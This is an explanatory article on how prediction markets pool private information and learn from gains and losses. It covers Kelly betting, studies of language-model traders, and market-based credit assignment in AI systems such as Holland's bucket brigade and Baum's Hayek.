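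In theory, the smallest bias is enough. If Bob's bit were 1 with probability 0.501, Ann would value the security at either £0.501 or £0.499, and an attentive Bob could tell which. He could not do so in a real market, where prices move by far more than a fifth of a penny. So although complete failure requires the probabilities to match exactly, most real traders would also fail if they nearly matched.

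The payments are also very uneven. With the bias of 0.7 and Hanson's market maker, Ann can expect to earn about £8 and Bob about £61. Neither bit is useful without the other, but Bob earns more because he completes the answer.

### Which questions a market can answer

*Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2005) shows when this kind of failure can happen. In its model, each trader holds one bit, and the security pays 1 or 0 depending on all the bits together. In every round, each trader honestly bids what he expects the security to pay. The market then announces the average bid, and the traders update their beliefs.

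They proved that the price is certain to reach the right answer, whatever the traders' starting probabilities, only if the payoff is a weighted threshold function of the bits. Such a function gives each bit a weight and pays if the weights of the bits that are 1 add up to at least a fixed threshold. Two examples with equal weights are "at least two of three countries", with a threshold of two, and "all three countries", with a threshold of three. For these functions, the price settles in at most as many rounds as there are bits.

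"The two bits differ" is not a weighted threshold function. The security must pay when only Ann's bit is 1 and when only Bob's is, so each person's weight must reach the threshold. It must not pay when both bits are 0, so the threshold must be above zero. But when both bits are 1, the weights then add up to at least twice the threshold, so the security pays even though the bits match.

The theorem covers all possible starting probabilities, so other functions may still work from some of them. *Common knowledge equilibrium of Boolean securities in distributed information market* (2020) shows that a market can compute securities like Ann and Bob's, with any number of bits, from suitable starting probabilities. *From prediction markets to interpretable collective intelligence* (2022) adds that the market fails only if the starting probabilities meet rather special conditions.

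A designer can also help by changing what people trade, but has to know which securities to add. If Ann and Bob could also trade a security that paid £1 whenever Ann's bit was 1, her trades in it would reveal her bit, and Bob could then price the original security. Plott and Sunder's markets with a separate security for each state had the same advantage.

Feigenbaum and colleagues assumed that traders bid honestly, but Ann might have reason to bluff. Suppose she sees a 0 in the market with the biased bit. The security is worth £0.70 to her, but she pushes the price down to £0.30, as if she had seen a 1. If Bob believes her and has a 1, he concludes that the bits match and pushes the price down to, say, £0.01. His trade shows Ann that the bits differ, so she buys until the price is close to £1. Her bluff costs £51 and the correction earns about £460. Bob may foresee this and refuse to trust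 her first trade, in which case her bit stays hidden.

Ostrovsky (2012) found a condition under which such tricks can only delay the right price. The security must be "separable", meaning that its price cannot get stuck, whatever the starting probabilities. A price is stuck if every trader would consider it exactly right whatever he had seen, even though the true value might be different. Ann and Bob's security is not separable, because with fair coins they both stay at £0.50. Ostrovsky proved that as the end of trading approaches, the price of a separable security converges to the value that all the traders' information together would justify. This holds in every equilibrium, that is, every set of strategies in which no trader could gain by changing his own.

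Roughly, the reason is that when the price is wrong and the answer is still in doubt, at least one trader knows something that makes him expect a different value. He can profit by trading on it, and he gains nothing by waiting forever. If a security is not separable, then for some starting probabilities there is an equilibrium in which the information stays hidden.

The result is impressive because it holds even when traders act strategically, but it requires them to work out what everyone else's trades imply. Galanis and Mikhalishchev also warn that a small change in what traders know can make a separable security non-separable, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. Galanis also describes earlier theoretical and experimental work in which traders who disliked unknown odds failed to pool their information even though the security was separable.

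### Measuring synergy

Ann and Bob's two fair bits are the purest case of synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend a way to measure it. Their starting point is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The usual unit is again called a bit, and here it means the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If X₁ and X₂ are two sources of information about a target Y, the total information they provide has four parts:

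I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. With fair coins, neither Ann's bit nor Bob's alone provides any information about whether the security will pay, but together they provide one bit, all of it synergistic. With the biased coin, Ann's bit alone provides about 0.12 bits and Bob's still provides none, so the other 0.88 bits are synergistic.

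Prices move only when some trader's own expectation moves, so a market cannot get started if the traders' information is purely synergistic. Once Ann's 0.12 bits have reached the price, Bob's information becomes useful and the market can find the whole answer. The traders' facts may contain a great deal of synergy long before the market uses any of it. In the case with two fair bits, an observer who saw both would know the answer, but no trader does, and the price does not reflect it.

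The calculation is simple for Ann and Bob because Bob's bit is uninformative alone, so the two sources have no information in common. In general, researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some of the properties people want in a definition contradict each other. The number of parts also grows so fast with the number of sources that a full breakdown becomes impractical with six or more.

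In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied measures of this kind to groups of language models. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each named a whole number, aiming for a total that matched a hidden target. They did not trade, and they had no prices or private clues. They could not see one another's guesses, did not know the size of the group, and learned after each round only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so the group does better when its members play different roles.

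Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions and 200 in which each model received a personality. In a further 200, the models had personalities and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of his tests asks whether the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next better than the members' separate guesses do. In symbols, with V for the group's error, X_k for the guess of member k, and t for the round, the score is

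I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).

A positive score is a sign of synergy. It is a cautious test, because information that several members share is subtracted several times.

After correction for bias, the typical score was above zero under all three sets of instructions. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had results that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce, so the finding depends on tests that combine many groups. Success rates did not differ significantly between the instructions, and synergy did not predict success by itself. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, which Riedl interprets as different roles combined with a shared aim.

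In the groups that were told to think about the others, the behaviour of any three members together predicted the group's next error better than chance, but adding the third member to the best pair barely improved the prediction. The coordination therefore came mainly from pairs of models moving together. Riedl tested only one task and cautions that this kind of synergy does not imply sophisticated thought. The measure also captures how well a group's behaviour predicts its own future, whereas cognitive synergy in a market would require the group to know something about the world that its members don't. A group could score highly without such knowledge.

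### Markets of language-model traders

Galanis directly tested whether language models can pool private information by trading. In January 2026 he ran 1,772 markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models that ran on a local computer. He grouped the models into twelve teams of three, and each trader had one, two or three turns. In April he ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four versions of the company question used separable securities, so in theory sophisticated traders should have found the right price every time.

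The table shows how often the final price was within 0.1 of the correct value for the four April teams and for the four January teams that scored highest on a general index of model ability.

| Version | The answer is Yes if | What had happened | Best January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two countries passed a million | All three did | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | All three countries did | Only A and B did | 86.8% | 100% |
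| Hard | All three countries did | All three did | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two countries did | All three did | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The perfect score in the medium version is the weakest evidence of pooling, because the last trader can set the right price while ignoring everyone else. He is always the one who knows about C, and he can tell from his own clue that the answer is No. In the hard version, the last trader has to work out both of the other clues from earlier prices, and even the April teams managed this only about half the time.

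In the very hard version, each trader knows the results for two countries but not the third. All three countries passed a million, so each trader sees two successes. The first trader, who doesn't know about A, reasons that a success there would make three successes and a failure would leave two, so he sets the price at 0.5. The others can infer from this price that he did not see two failures, because then he would have known the answer was No.

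The second trader doesn't know B's result and leaves the price at 0.5. If he had seen that A succeeded and C failed, he would have known that B succeeded, because the first trader had not seen two failures. He would then have moved the price to 1. If both A and C had failed, he would have moved it to zero. The unchanged price therefore shows that C succeeded. The third trader was missing only that fact, so he should now move the price to zero.

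The puzzle is an old one in which people guess the colours of their own hats. When Galanis asked the models about it separately, they described it fairly accurately, but their comments during trading suggested that none of them recognised it. More capable models were badly wrong less often, but they weren't right more often. The share of very hard markets that ended within 0.1 of the wrong extreme was 30.3% for all the January teams and 10.4% for the April teams, while the share that ended near 0.5 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. Galanis compares this with experiments on people, most of whom manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others think, but he did not run the same markets with human traders.

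In half the markets, the models could also post public comments. Three honest comments would have solved any version of the problem, yet allowing comments made no significant difference to accuracy. The models wrote 83.5 words on average in their private notes and 40 in their public messages, and they often kept their clues to themselves. They did not become noticeably more open on their own last turn, when they could no longer gain by saving a clue for a later trade. They opened up mainly in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when round 6 was not the last.

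Language models also have trouble pooling clues when they talk instead of trading. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites HiddenBench, a test of 15 models. Groups whose members each had part of the evidence answered 30.1% of the questions correctly, while a single model with all the evidence answered 80.7%. The weakness in Galanis's markets may therefore come partly from the models, not only from the use of prices.

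Discussion can work better if the designers plan what evidence each participant gets. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives each model some shared evidence and some that no other model has, then lets them exchange excerpts from their reasoning. In one example from a real prediction market, models with identical evidence all settled on the same wrong forecast, while models with different evidence corrected themselves, and their squared error fell from 0.45 to 0.004. A single example shows only that such a correction is possible, but it illustrates why a group's members need different evidence to pool.

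In other experiments with language-model traders, prices have less knowledge to pool. The traders in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) are all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and each sees the question and the current prices but gets no private clue. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, gave models a pair of clues like Ann and Bob's, but the joint answer came from a model that saw both, so no price had to combine them.

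Even when a price is right, the evidence behind it can remain private. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market where traders can submit evidence as well as bets, and the evidence helps settle the question. This would help Ann and Bob if the market paid them for showing their bits, because each would then have a reason to submit a bit that cannot move the price. The market would also have to check that the evidence was genuine, and according to the paper, the standard methods are unsuitable for this.

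## How gains and losses make a market learn

The traders in Galanis's markets bet on one question and then stopped. Most markets run much longer, and each settled bet moves money from people who judged badly to people who judged well. Traders with more money have more influence on prices, so the next price depends partly on who was right last time. If traders bet by one particular rule, this shift of money is mathematically the same as learning from evidence. Under other conditions, it can fail to make prices more accurate, or even make a good price worse.

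### Staking wealth in proportion to belief

A trader who thinks a share is too cheap has to decide how much of his money to spend on it. Spending everything maximises his expected profit, but doing that every time will almost certainly bankrupt him. Spending the same small sum each time is safer, but then his bets don't grow as he gets richer.

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked out the betting rule that makes money grow fastest in the long run. He imagined a gambler who receives tips over a communication channel. At fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the channel transmits information. For example, a gambler who always hears the result of a fair coin toss in advance receives one bit per bet and can double his money every time.

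The rule is to divide all of one's wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose Carol has £100 and believes that an event has a 0.8 chance of happening. A Yes share costs £0.60 and a No share costs £0.40. Carol spends £80 on 133.3 Yes shares and £20 on 50 No shares. One share of each kind always pays £1 in total, so 50 pairs pay £50 whatever happens. In effect, she has kept £50 and spent £50 on the other 83.3 Yes shares.

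A direct formula gives the same stake. When the trader's probability p is higher than the price m of a Yes share, he should stake the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of his wealth on Yes. For Carol, this is 0.2/0.4, or half. The rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which determines long-run growth when gains and losses compound.

### Wealth as a Bayesian weight

In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) worked out what happens when everyone in a market bets this way. Their traders take the price as given and, unlike Ann and Bob, infer nothing from it.

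Let wᵢ be trader i's share of all the money in the market and pᵢ the probability he gives the event. He spends wᵢpᵢ on Yes shares. If we count all the money as 1, the winning shares must pay out 1 in total, so there is one unit of Yes shares, and its price is whatever people spend on it:

m = Σ wᵢpᵢ

The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth. Trader i owns wᵢpᵢ/m of the Yes shares. If the event happens, that becomes his new share of the money:

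new wᵢ = wᵢpᵢ / m

If the event does not happen, his new share is wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m).

These formulas are the same as Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then divides by the total. Here the hypotheses are "Carol's probability is right", "Dev's probability is right" and so on, and each trader's wealth serves as the prior probability.

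Suppose Dev also has £100 but gives the event a probability of 0.4. The price is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, which is £0.60. Carol stakes £50 on Yes and Dev stakes £33.33 on No, so each gets 83.3 shares. If the event happens, Carol ends up with £133.33 and Dev with £66.67.

| | Before | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol's share of the money (belief 0.8) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.250 |
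| Dev's share of the money (belief 0.4) | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| Price of a Yes share in the next round | £0.60 | £0.667 | £0.50 |

The market's forecast has moved from 0.60 to 0.667 or 0.50, although neither trader has changed their mind. Learning requires a lasting trace, and here that trace is in the distribution of money rather than in anyone's memory.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders, who started with equal wealth and fixed beliefs spread at random between 0 and 1, and bet on the same kind of event 150 times. The price stayed very close to the proportion of times the event had happened so far. After the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest traders were those with beliefs near two-thirds. The spread of wealth almost exactly matched the beliefs that a statistician who started with no idea of the true probability would hold after seeing the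 same 15 results.

The true probability in this simulation was 0.5, about the same as the average initial belief, so the price had little room to improve. If the true probability had been 0.9, the price would have had to move much further. The same formula gives a price of about 0.89 after 150 rounds in which the event happens 135 times.

### How close the market comes to its best trader

Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse the market can do than its best trader. They scored forecasts by log loss, which is ln(1/q) for a forecaster who gave probability q to what actually happened. If the event happens, Carol's forecast of 0.8 costs her 0.22 and Dev's forecast of 0.4 costs him 0.92. Let L be the market's total loss over all rounds and Lᵢ the total loss of trader i, who starts with share wᵢ of the money. Then, for every trader,

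L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

Regret is the amount by which a forecaster's loss exceeds that of the best available choice, and the formula limits the market's regret. The proof follows one trader's share of the money. In each round, his share is multiplied by the probability he gave to the result and divided by the probability the price gave it. Over all the rounds, these factors multiply to e^(L − Lᵢ), so his final share is wᵢe^(L − Lᵢ). A share can't exceed 1, so taking logarithms gives the formula.

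With 100 equally rich traders, the market's total loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. This limit is the same after ten rounds or ten million, so the average extra loss per round shrinks towards zero. The limit holds even if an opponent picks the results to make the market do as badly as possible, and nobody has to know in advance who the best trader is.

The guarantee depends on how people bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that a Kelly bettor will come to dominate traders who bet differently and forecast no better. But he may also take money from someone who forecasts better and bets badly, which makes the price less accurate. Differences in traders' gains therefore reflect betting skill as well as judgement, unless everyone bets by Kelly's rule.

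Traders may also learn for themselves. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare two kinds of learner. Bayesian learners start with a list of possible explanations and shift their belief among them. No-regret learners need no such list, because they adjust their bets so that their average regret, compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, goes to zero. If two traders start with equal wealth, then

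ln(wealth of A / wealth of B) = regret of B − regret of A.

A trader therefore survives only if his regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount. This standard is stricter than the usual one in computer science, where a trader whose regret after T rounds is ln T counts as an excellent learner because his regret per round soon becomes tiny. If a rival's regret stays constant, that trader's wealth relative to the rival's shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so after 1,000 rounds it is about a thousandth of what it was.

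A Bayesian learner whose finite list of hypotheses includes the truth will eventually take nearly all the money from a no-regret learner. If the list misses the truth even slightly, the no-regret learner wins instead, though this can take a long time. Against a rival with constant regret, a trader whose probabilities are off by ε can keep a large share of the market for a number of rounds that grows like 1/ε². For an error of one percentage point, that is about 10,000 rounds. High-frequency traders may get to make that many comparable bets, but people who bet on elections do not.

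### How a right price can become a wrong one

Suppose the true chance of the event in Carol and Dev's market is 0.6 in every round. Their first price, £0.60, is exactly right, although each trader's forecast is off by 0.2. But log loss penalises the two errors differently. Carol's average log loss per round is 0.105 higher than a perfect forecaster's, and Dev's is 0.081 higher. Money moves back and forth between them for thousands of rounds, but in the long run nearly all of it goes to Dev, and the price settles near £0.40.

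The market has followed Bayes' rule throughout, yet its final forecast is worse than its first. This is consistent with the regret bound, which compares the market with its best single trader, Dev, and not with the average of two traders who err in opposite directions. Easley and colleagues describe the same weakness in a Bayesian learner with a finite list of explanations, who always settles on the single best one even when a mixture would earn more.

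Averages of this kind are often hard to beat. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online contest called ProbabilitySports, in which the plain average of all the forecasts did better than 99.7% of the participants. A market that let its single best forecaster take all the money would lose the accuracy that comes from different forecasters' errors cancelling out.

More cautious betting can prevent this. Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends, because the full amount makes their wealth swing too much. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this "fractional Kelly" betting is equivalent to full Kelly betting by someone who has moved his belief part of the way towards the market price. If Carol and Dev both bet half the recommended amount, each acts on the average of their own belief and the price. When Dev has nearly all the money and the price is close to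 0.4, Carol acts on a belief of about 0.6, which is the true probability, so she wins money back from him. When she has nearly all the money and the price is close to 0.8, Dev also acts on a belief of about 0.6 and wins money back from her. Neither can drive the other out, and their betting keeps pulling the price away from 0.4 and 0.8.

The disadvantage of smaller bets is a less stable price. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation with traders who bet a fifth of the recommended amount. Money stayed more evenly spread, but the price kept swinging after the event's observed frequency had settled near 0.5. The price behaved like an average that gives less weight to older results, with a result from 17 rounds earlier counting about half as much as the latest one.

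### When the world changes

A market that has learned one state of the world thoroughly can be slow to learn another. Suppose the true chance of the event is 0.8 for 100 rounds and then drops to 0.4. Carol is right at first, and after 100 rounds Dev typically has less than a trillionth of a pound of the £200 they started with. Dev is right from then on, but he has so little money that he needs about 88 more rounds to catch up with Carol. If the first period had lasted 1,000 rounds, he would need nearly 880. In a real market, where the smallest coin is a penny, he would have gone bankrupt long before the change, and the price would stay at 0.8 permanently.

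Easley and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single Bayesian investor. Even one change in the world can make his regret grow in proportion to the total number of rounds. By the time the change comes, he believes the old explanation so strongly that new evidence takes a very long time to change his mind.

One proposed repair is for the investor to add 1/t² to the weight of every explanation after round t, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Explanations that look wrong keep a small weight, so they can recover quickly. If the world never changes, the investor's regret is still constant with high probability. If it does change, his regret grows with the number of changes times the logarithm of the number of rounds.

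In a market, the equivalent would be a small tax on wealth, with the proceeds shared equally among all the traders. After 100 rounds it would leave Dev with at least a ten-thousandth of the money, and he could catch up in about 24 rounds instead of 88. So a market that has to cope with change should not let losing traders disappear completely, although supporting them makes the market slightly less accurate while the world stays the same.

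New traders can also restore diversity, but too many may keep the market from settling. In the model from *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new people with random beliefs keep replacing existing traders, and beliefs never converge. Lucky traders can also become richer than smart ones in this model.

### Wrong traders who stay rich

Economists used the idea of selection by wealth long before anyone compared it with machine learning. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that an economy selects firms by the profits they actually make, whatever reasoning led to them. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his claim that "realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success". Milton Friedman similarly argued that traders with irrational beliefs lose money, so they cannot influence prices for long.

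In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that accurate beliefs win in complete markets, where people can buy a payoff for every possible outcome, but only if traders are otherwise alike. Wealth depends on how much people save as well as how well they bet. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.5. One Kelly bettor knows this but spends 2% of his wealth each round and reinvests the rest. Another believes the chance is 0.55 but spends only 1%. Relative to the first, the second trader loses about 0.5% per round through his mistaken bets and gains about 1% by saving more. He eventually owns nearly everything, and the price is close to £0.55.

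Another problem is that traders in incomplete markets may be unable to bet on what they disagree about. Suppose a tin mine's output can be high, medium or low, and the only available security pays if output is low. Two traders agree on the chance of low output, but only one of them knows how likely the other two outcomes are. Neither has a reason to bet against the other, so no money moves to the one who knows more. Coury and Sciubba show that incomplete markets allow a range of beliefs to survive, including some that never approach the truth, however patient the traders are.

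Even where trade is possible, a mistake can be profitable. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models "noise traders" who misjudge how much the returns on an investment vary. Those who underestimate the risk invest more in risky assets, which pay more on average because most people want to avoid them. They can therefore earn higher average returns than rational investors who dislike risk just as much. In the model, they almost certainly end up with a large share of all wealth, even though they take too much risk and spend more.

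This result assumes that noise traders do not affect prices. In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004) object that traders can affect prices even when they have very little money. They show that a trader with permanently wrong beliefs never survives if everyone tries to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, as Kelly bettors do, but can sometimes survive if people have other attitudes to risk.

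Their objection also weakens Friedman's argument, because irrational traders can distort prices even while they are disappearing from the market. In one of their examples, a company will pay a dividend between 0 and 1, and its stock costs 0.50. A trader with almost no money then buys claims that pay mainly if the dividend is very low. Everyone else would be poor in that case and would badly want the money, so even small purchases make these claims much more expensive. The stock pays little in that same case, so it becomes less valuable by comparison, and its price falls to about 0.25. This can't happen in Carol and Dev's market, because the total amount of money there is the same whether or not the event happens.

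### A small market of Claude agents

Qian's experiment, published as a preprint in July 2026, tested some of these predictions with copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.8. The study was small, with a single author and only one model, but Qian published the predictions and pass marks before running it. The first part was about information and wealth.

The agents received clues about which of eight possible states had occurred and stated a probability for each state. Qian tested four set-ups, in which the clues were separate, overlapping, identical or noisy. He measured how much information each agent claimed to have by how far, on average, its stated probabilities moved from those it would have stated without a clue. He then calculated how fast each agent's wealth would grow if it bet according to those probabilities in a parimutuel pool, where those who back the winning outcome share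 all the stakes in proportion to their bets.

Kelly's theory predicts that the difference between two agents' growth rates equals the difference in their information. Qian measured both in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. The largest mismatch between the two was 0.046 nats, just under the pre-registered limit of 0.05. For comparison, an agent certain of the right state would have 2.08 nats of information.

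Qian calculated both quantities from the same stated probabilities, so they must match if those probabilities are well calibrated. An agent that claimed more certainty than its clues justified would have broken the rule, so the result mainly shows that these agents judged simple clues accurately.

In the control with two clues like Ann and Bob's fair bits, agents that saw only one clue gained nothing. When an agent saw both clues, its stated probabilities were worth 0.621 nats, about 90% of the possible 0.693 and above the pass mark of 0.347. Mechanically combining the probabilities of two agents that each saw one clue still gave zero.

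The agents also bet against one another in live markets, five of which included agents with better and worse clues. In all five, the best-informed agent ended up with at least 99.9% of the money. The paper's summary reports that this agent took nearly all the money in only four, but four is the number of markets in which the complete ranking by wealth matched the ranking by information. In the fifth, two agents tied at zero. In a first attempt, the software could read only 36% of the agents' bets and replaced the rest with even bets across all outcomes, so Qian corrected the instructions and ran all the markets again.

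These markets lasted no more than 18 rounds, far too few for selection between traders of nearly equal skill. Wealth moved so fast partly because the agents often staked everything on one outcome, which Kelly's rule allows only for someone who is certain. The danger of such bets was visible in another set of five markets, where some agents received identical clues and should have ended up equally rich. Of the four markets that Qian could score, two ended in equal shares, one in a split of 75% to 25%, and one in 62.5% to 37.5%. Qian attributes the unequal results to random variation in the models' answers, which could make one agent bet differently from another with the same clues in a single round and lose money that it never recovered.

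## How payments assign credit in machines built as markets

When Carol wins a bet, it is clear who earned the money, but joint work is harder to reward. A program might take fifty steps to solve a puzzle and receive a single reward at the end, which doesn't show which steps helped and which nearly ruined the attempt. Working out how much each step or member contributed to a joint result is called credit assignment. Since the 1980s, some AI researchers have tried to do this by building a program as a market, in which small agents pay one another for the right to act. In theory, such payments can lead selfish agents to the best solution, and small experiments support this. The most ambitious recent attempt, a market of language models, has produced some high scores, but these may come more from rewriting the agents' instructions than from trade.

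### One reward and three agents

The agents in such a machine trade the right to act next. The agent that wins an auction pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The winner then changes the state of the task, for instance by moving a puzzle piece, and collects any reward this brings. It sells the new state to the next winner for the amount of that winner's bid.

Suppose a task takes three steps and brings a reward of 10 only after the last. Agent A wins the first auction with a bid of 4. Nobody has acted before A, so it pays the house, an account outside the market. Agent B wins the second auction and pays A 7. Agent C wins the third, pays B 9, finishes the task and collects the 10.

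| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 1 |

A never receives the reward. It profits because B was willing to pay for the result of A's work, and B was willing because C would pay for the result of B's. An agent that had made a useless first move would have paid 4 and found no buyer. The agents' profits add up to 6, which is the reward minus the payment to the house, so trade among them creates no money.

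Each agent's profit reflects how much competition it faced, not how important its step was. All three steps were essential, yet A earned three times as much as C. Suppose D can do the same job as C. D can bid 9.50 and still gain 0.50, C can reply with 9.80, and the bidding can continue until it is close to 10, the most that either could pay without a loss. B then receives nearly 10 for a state it bought for 7, so B's rivals have a reason to bid nearly 10 for that state. A's rivals do the same one step earlier, and almost the whole reward ends up with the house. The agents now earn almost nothing, but each price is correct, because a competent group can turn any of these states into a reward of 10.

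Prices also help to choose between agents. If B fails half the time and leaves a worthless state when it does, the state it buys is worth only 5 to it. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can bid up to 8 and take over the job. If enough agents are that reliable, competition raises A's selling price to 8. In general, the price of a state s approaches

V(s) = the highest expected value, over all agents, of [reward + V(next state)].

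This is a form of the Bellman equation, which is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Prices take time to satisfy it. If all bids start at zero, the first success enriches only the last agent. Competition for its place then raises the price of the state before it, which enriches the second-to-last agent on the next attempt, and so on back along the chain.

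### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

John Holland introduced this system of payments in 1985 and called it the bucket brigade. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe his agents as simple rules, each with a condition and an action. The rules bid to post messages on a board that every rule could read, and the winners paid their bids to the winners of the previous step.

In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber let agents set their own bids and required payments to conserve credit, so that no agent could receive money that another had not paid. This requirement prevents two agents from growing rich by passing a task back and forth without finishing it, because the agents as a group can gain only from outside rewards. Schmidhuber later adapted the bucket brigade to neural networks, replacing payments with changes in connection strength.

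Mark Miller and Eric Drexler applied markets to a different problem, allocating a computer's resources. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), they proposed "agoric" systems, from the Greek word for a marketplace. The owners of storage space and processor time charge the programs that use them. Each program passes its costs on to the program or person it serves, perhaps with a royalty added, and the final user pays for everything. A program that needs a fast answer can outbid one that can wait, so a central scheduler doesn't need information about why the answer is urgent.

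Miller and Drexler expected some central planning to remain alongside trade. They took up Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. One answer is that trading itself takes work, such as negotiation and accounting. For very small programs this work would outweigh any benefit, so *Markets and Computation* predicts "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", just as in human economies.

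Eric Baum returned to the bucket brigade in the 1990s with a program called Hayek. At each step, the program sold the right to act and collect rewards to a single agent, which in effect owned the whole task until the next sale. Single ownership matters because sharing weakens the link between what an agent does and what it earns. If several agents act at once and divide the proceeds, one can collect its share for doing nothing, or take a small reward now and leave the others with a task they can no longer finish. A sole owner that spoils the task has to sell it at a lower price.

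In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum claimed three benefits for the price mechanism. The price of using an agent becomes an estimate of the future reward from using it, the auction chooses the agent with the highest estimate, and a new agent can enter only if it is expected to do better than its direct competitors. Baum tested his program on Blocks World, a simulated puzzle about moving blocks between stacks. The program had to discover that the goal was to copy a stack, and then plan moves as in the Towers of Hanoi, where a player often has to move several pieces out of the way to reach one.

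Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, reported that Hayek had learned to solve more complex Blocks World problems than any earlier learning algorithm. It could solve any such problem efficiently if it received intermediate rewards and some simple features (ready-made descriptions of the blocks). Intermediate rewards make credit assignment easier because payments pass back through fewer steps. The comparison did not include planning programs that people had written for these problems.

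### Second-price auctions and cloned agents

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) set out to give the first proof that agents pursuing their own profit in such a market would together find the best way to do a task. One difficulty is that an agent that pays its own bid wants to bid as little as it can. If C has no strong rival, it will offer B only 1 instead of 9, and B will then have little reason to pay A.

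Chang and colleagues therefore used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a state is worth 8 to an agent. Bidding 8 is then its best choice whatever the others do:

- If the best rival bid is 6, it wins and gains 2. A bid of 7 would have gained the same.
- If the best rival bid is 7.50, it gains 0.50. A bid of 7 would have lost the auction.
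- If the best rival bid is 9, it loses the auction. Outbidding the rival would have cost it 1.

A chain of such auctions can still get stuck with the wrong winner and a price bubble. In the basic version, the new winner pays only the second-highest bid, but the previous agent receives the highest, so the difference is new money. Chang and colleagues give an example in which a state is worth 1 to a worse agent and 2 to a better one. The worse agent bids 100 and the better one bids 0. The worse agent wins and pays nothing, while the agent before it receives 100 for a state worth no more than 2. The better agent cannot gain by changing its bid, because it would have to pay 100 to win.

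Chang and colleagues solved this problem by giving every agent a clone with the same ability. If everyone bids honestly, the best agent and its clone make the same bid, so the winner pays what the previous agent receives. They proved that honest bidding is then an equilibrium, and that the group's choices are the best possible for the whole task. The proof shows that the agents have no reason to leave this outcome once they reach it, but not that learning agents will reach it.

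To find out whether they do, the researchers trained agents in several small environments. One was a row of six positions with a reward of 0.8 for reaching the far end within 20 moves. One kind of agent moved right and the other moved left. The table shows what happened to the bids.

| Payment rule | Without clones | With clones |
|---|---|---|
| Winner pays its own bid to the previous agent | Close to zero | The reward spread back along the row |
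| Winner pays the second-highest bid, and the previous agent receives the same amount | Close to zero | The same, with bids nearer the true values |
| Winner pays the second-highest bid, but the previous agent receives the highest | Bubbles, with left-movers outbidding right-movers | Bubbles |

The second rule with clones also learned the task fastest. The experiment supports Schmidhuber's insistence on conserving credit, but shows that conservation is not enough without competition.

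In another test, the agents were ready-made skills for opening a red door and walking to a green or a blue goal. The researchers first rewarded reaching the green goal, then switched the reward to the blue one. The market adapted much faster than a single neural network choosing among the same skills. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because each agent can correct its own bid without disturbing the others. More connections changed in the single network than in the market, and by larger amounts, which fits this explanation, though they call the evidence suggestive.

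In a third test, the market chose pairs of image transformations that made shifted and rotated digits readable to an existing classifier, and it scored 0.933 out of 1 on average. In all these tests, the designers supplied the actions, and the market had to learn only which agent should act when.

### Deep and wide markets

All these machines sell the entire task as a single item. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this a "deep" market, because one good passes through a long series of owners. They also propose a "wide" market, in which the state of the world consists of many separate goods. An agent might buy iron ore, turn it into steel and sell the steel, without needing to estimate the value of anything else. Many agents could work at the same time.

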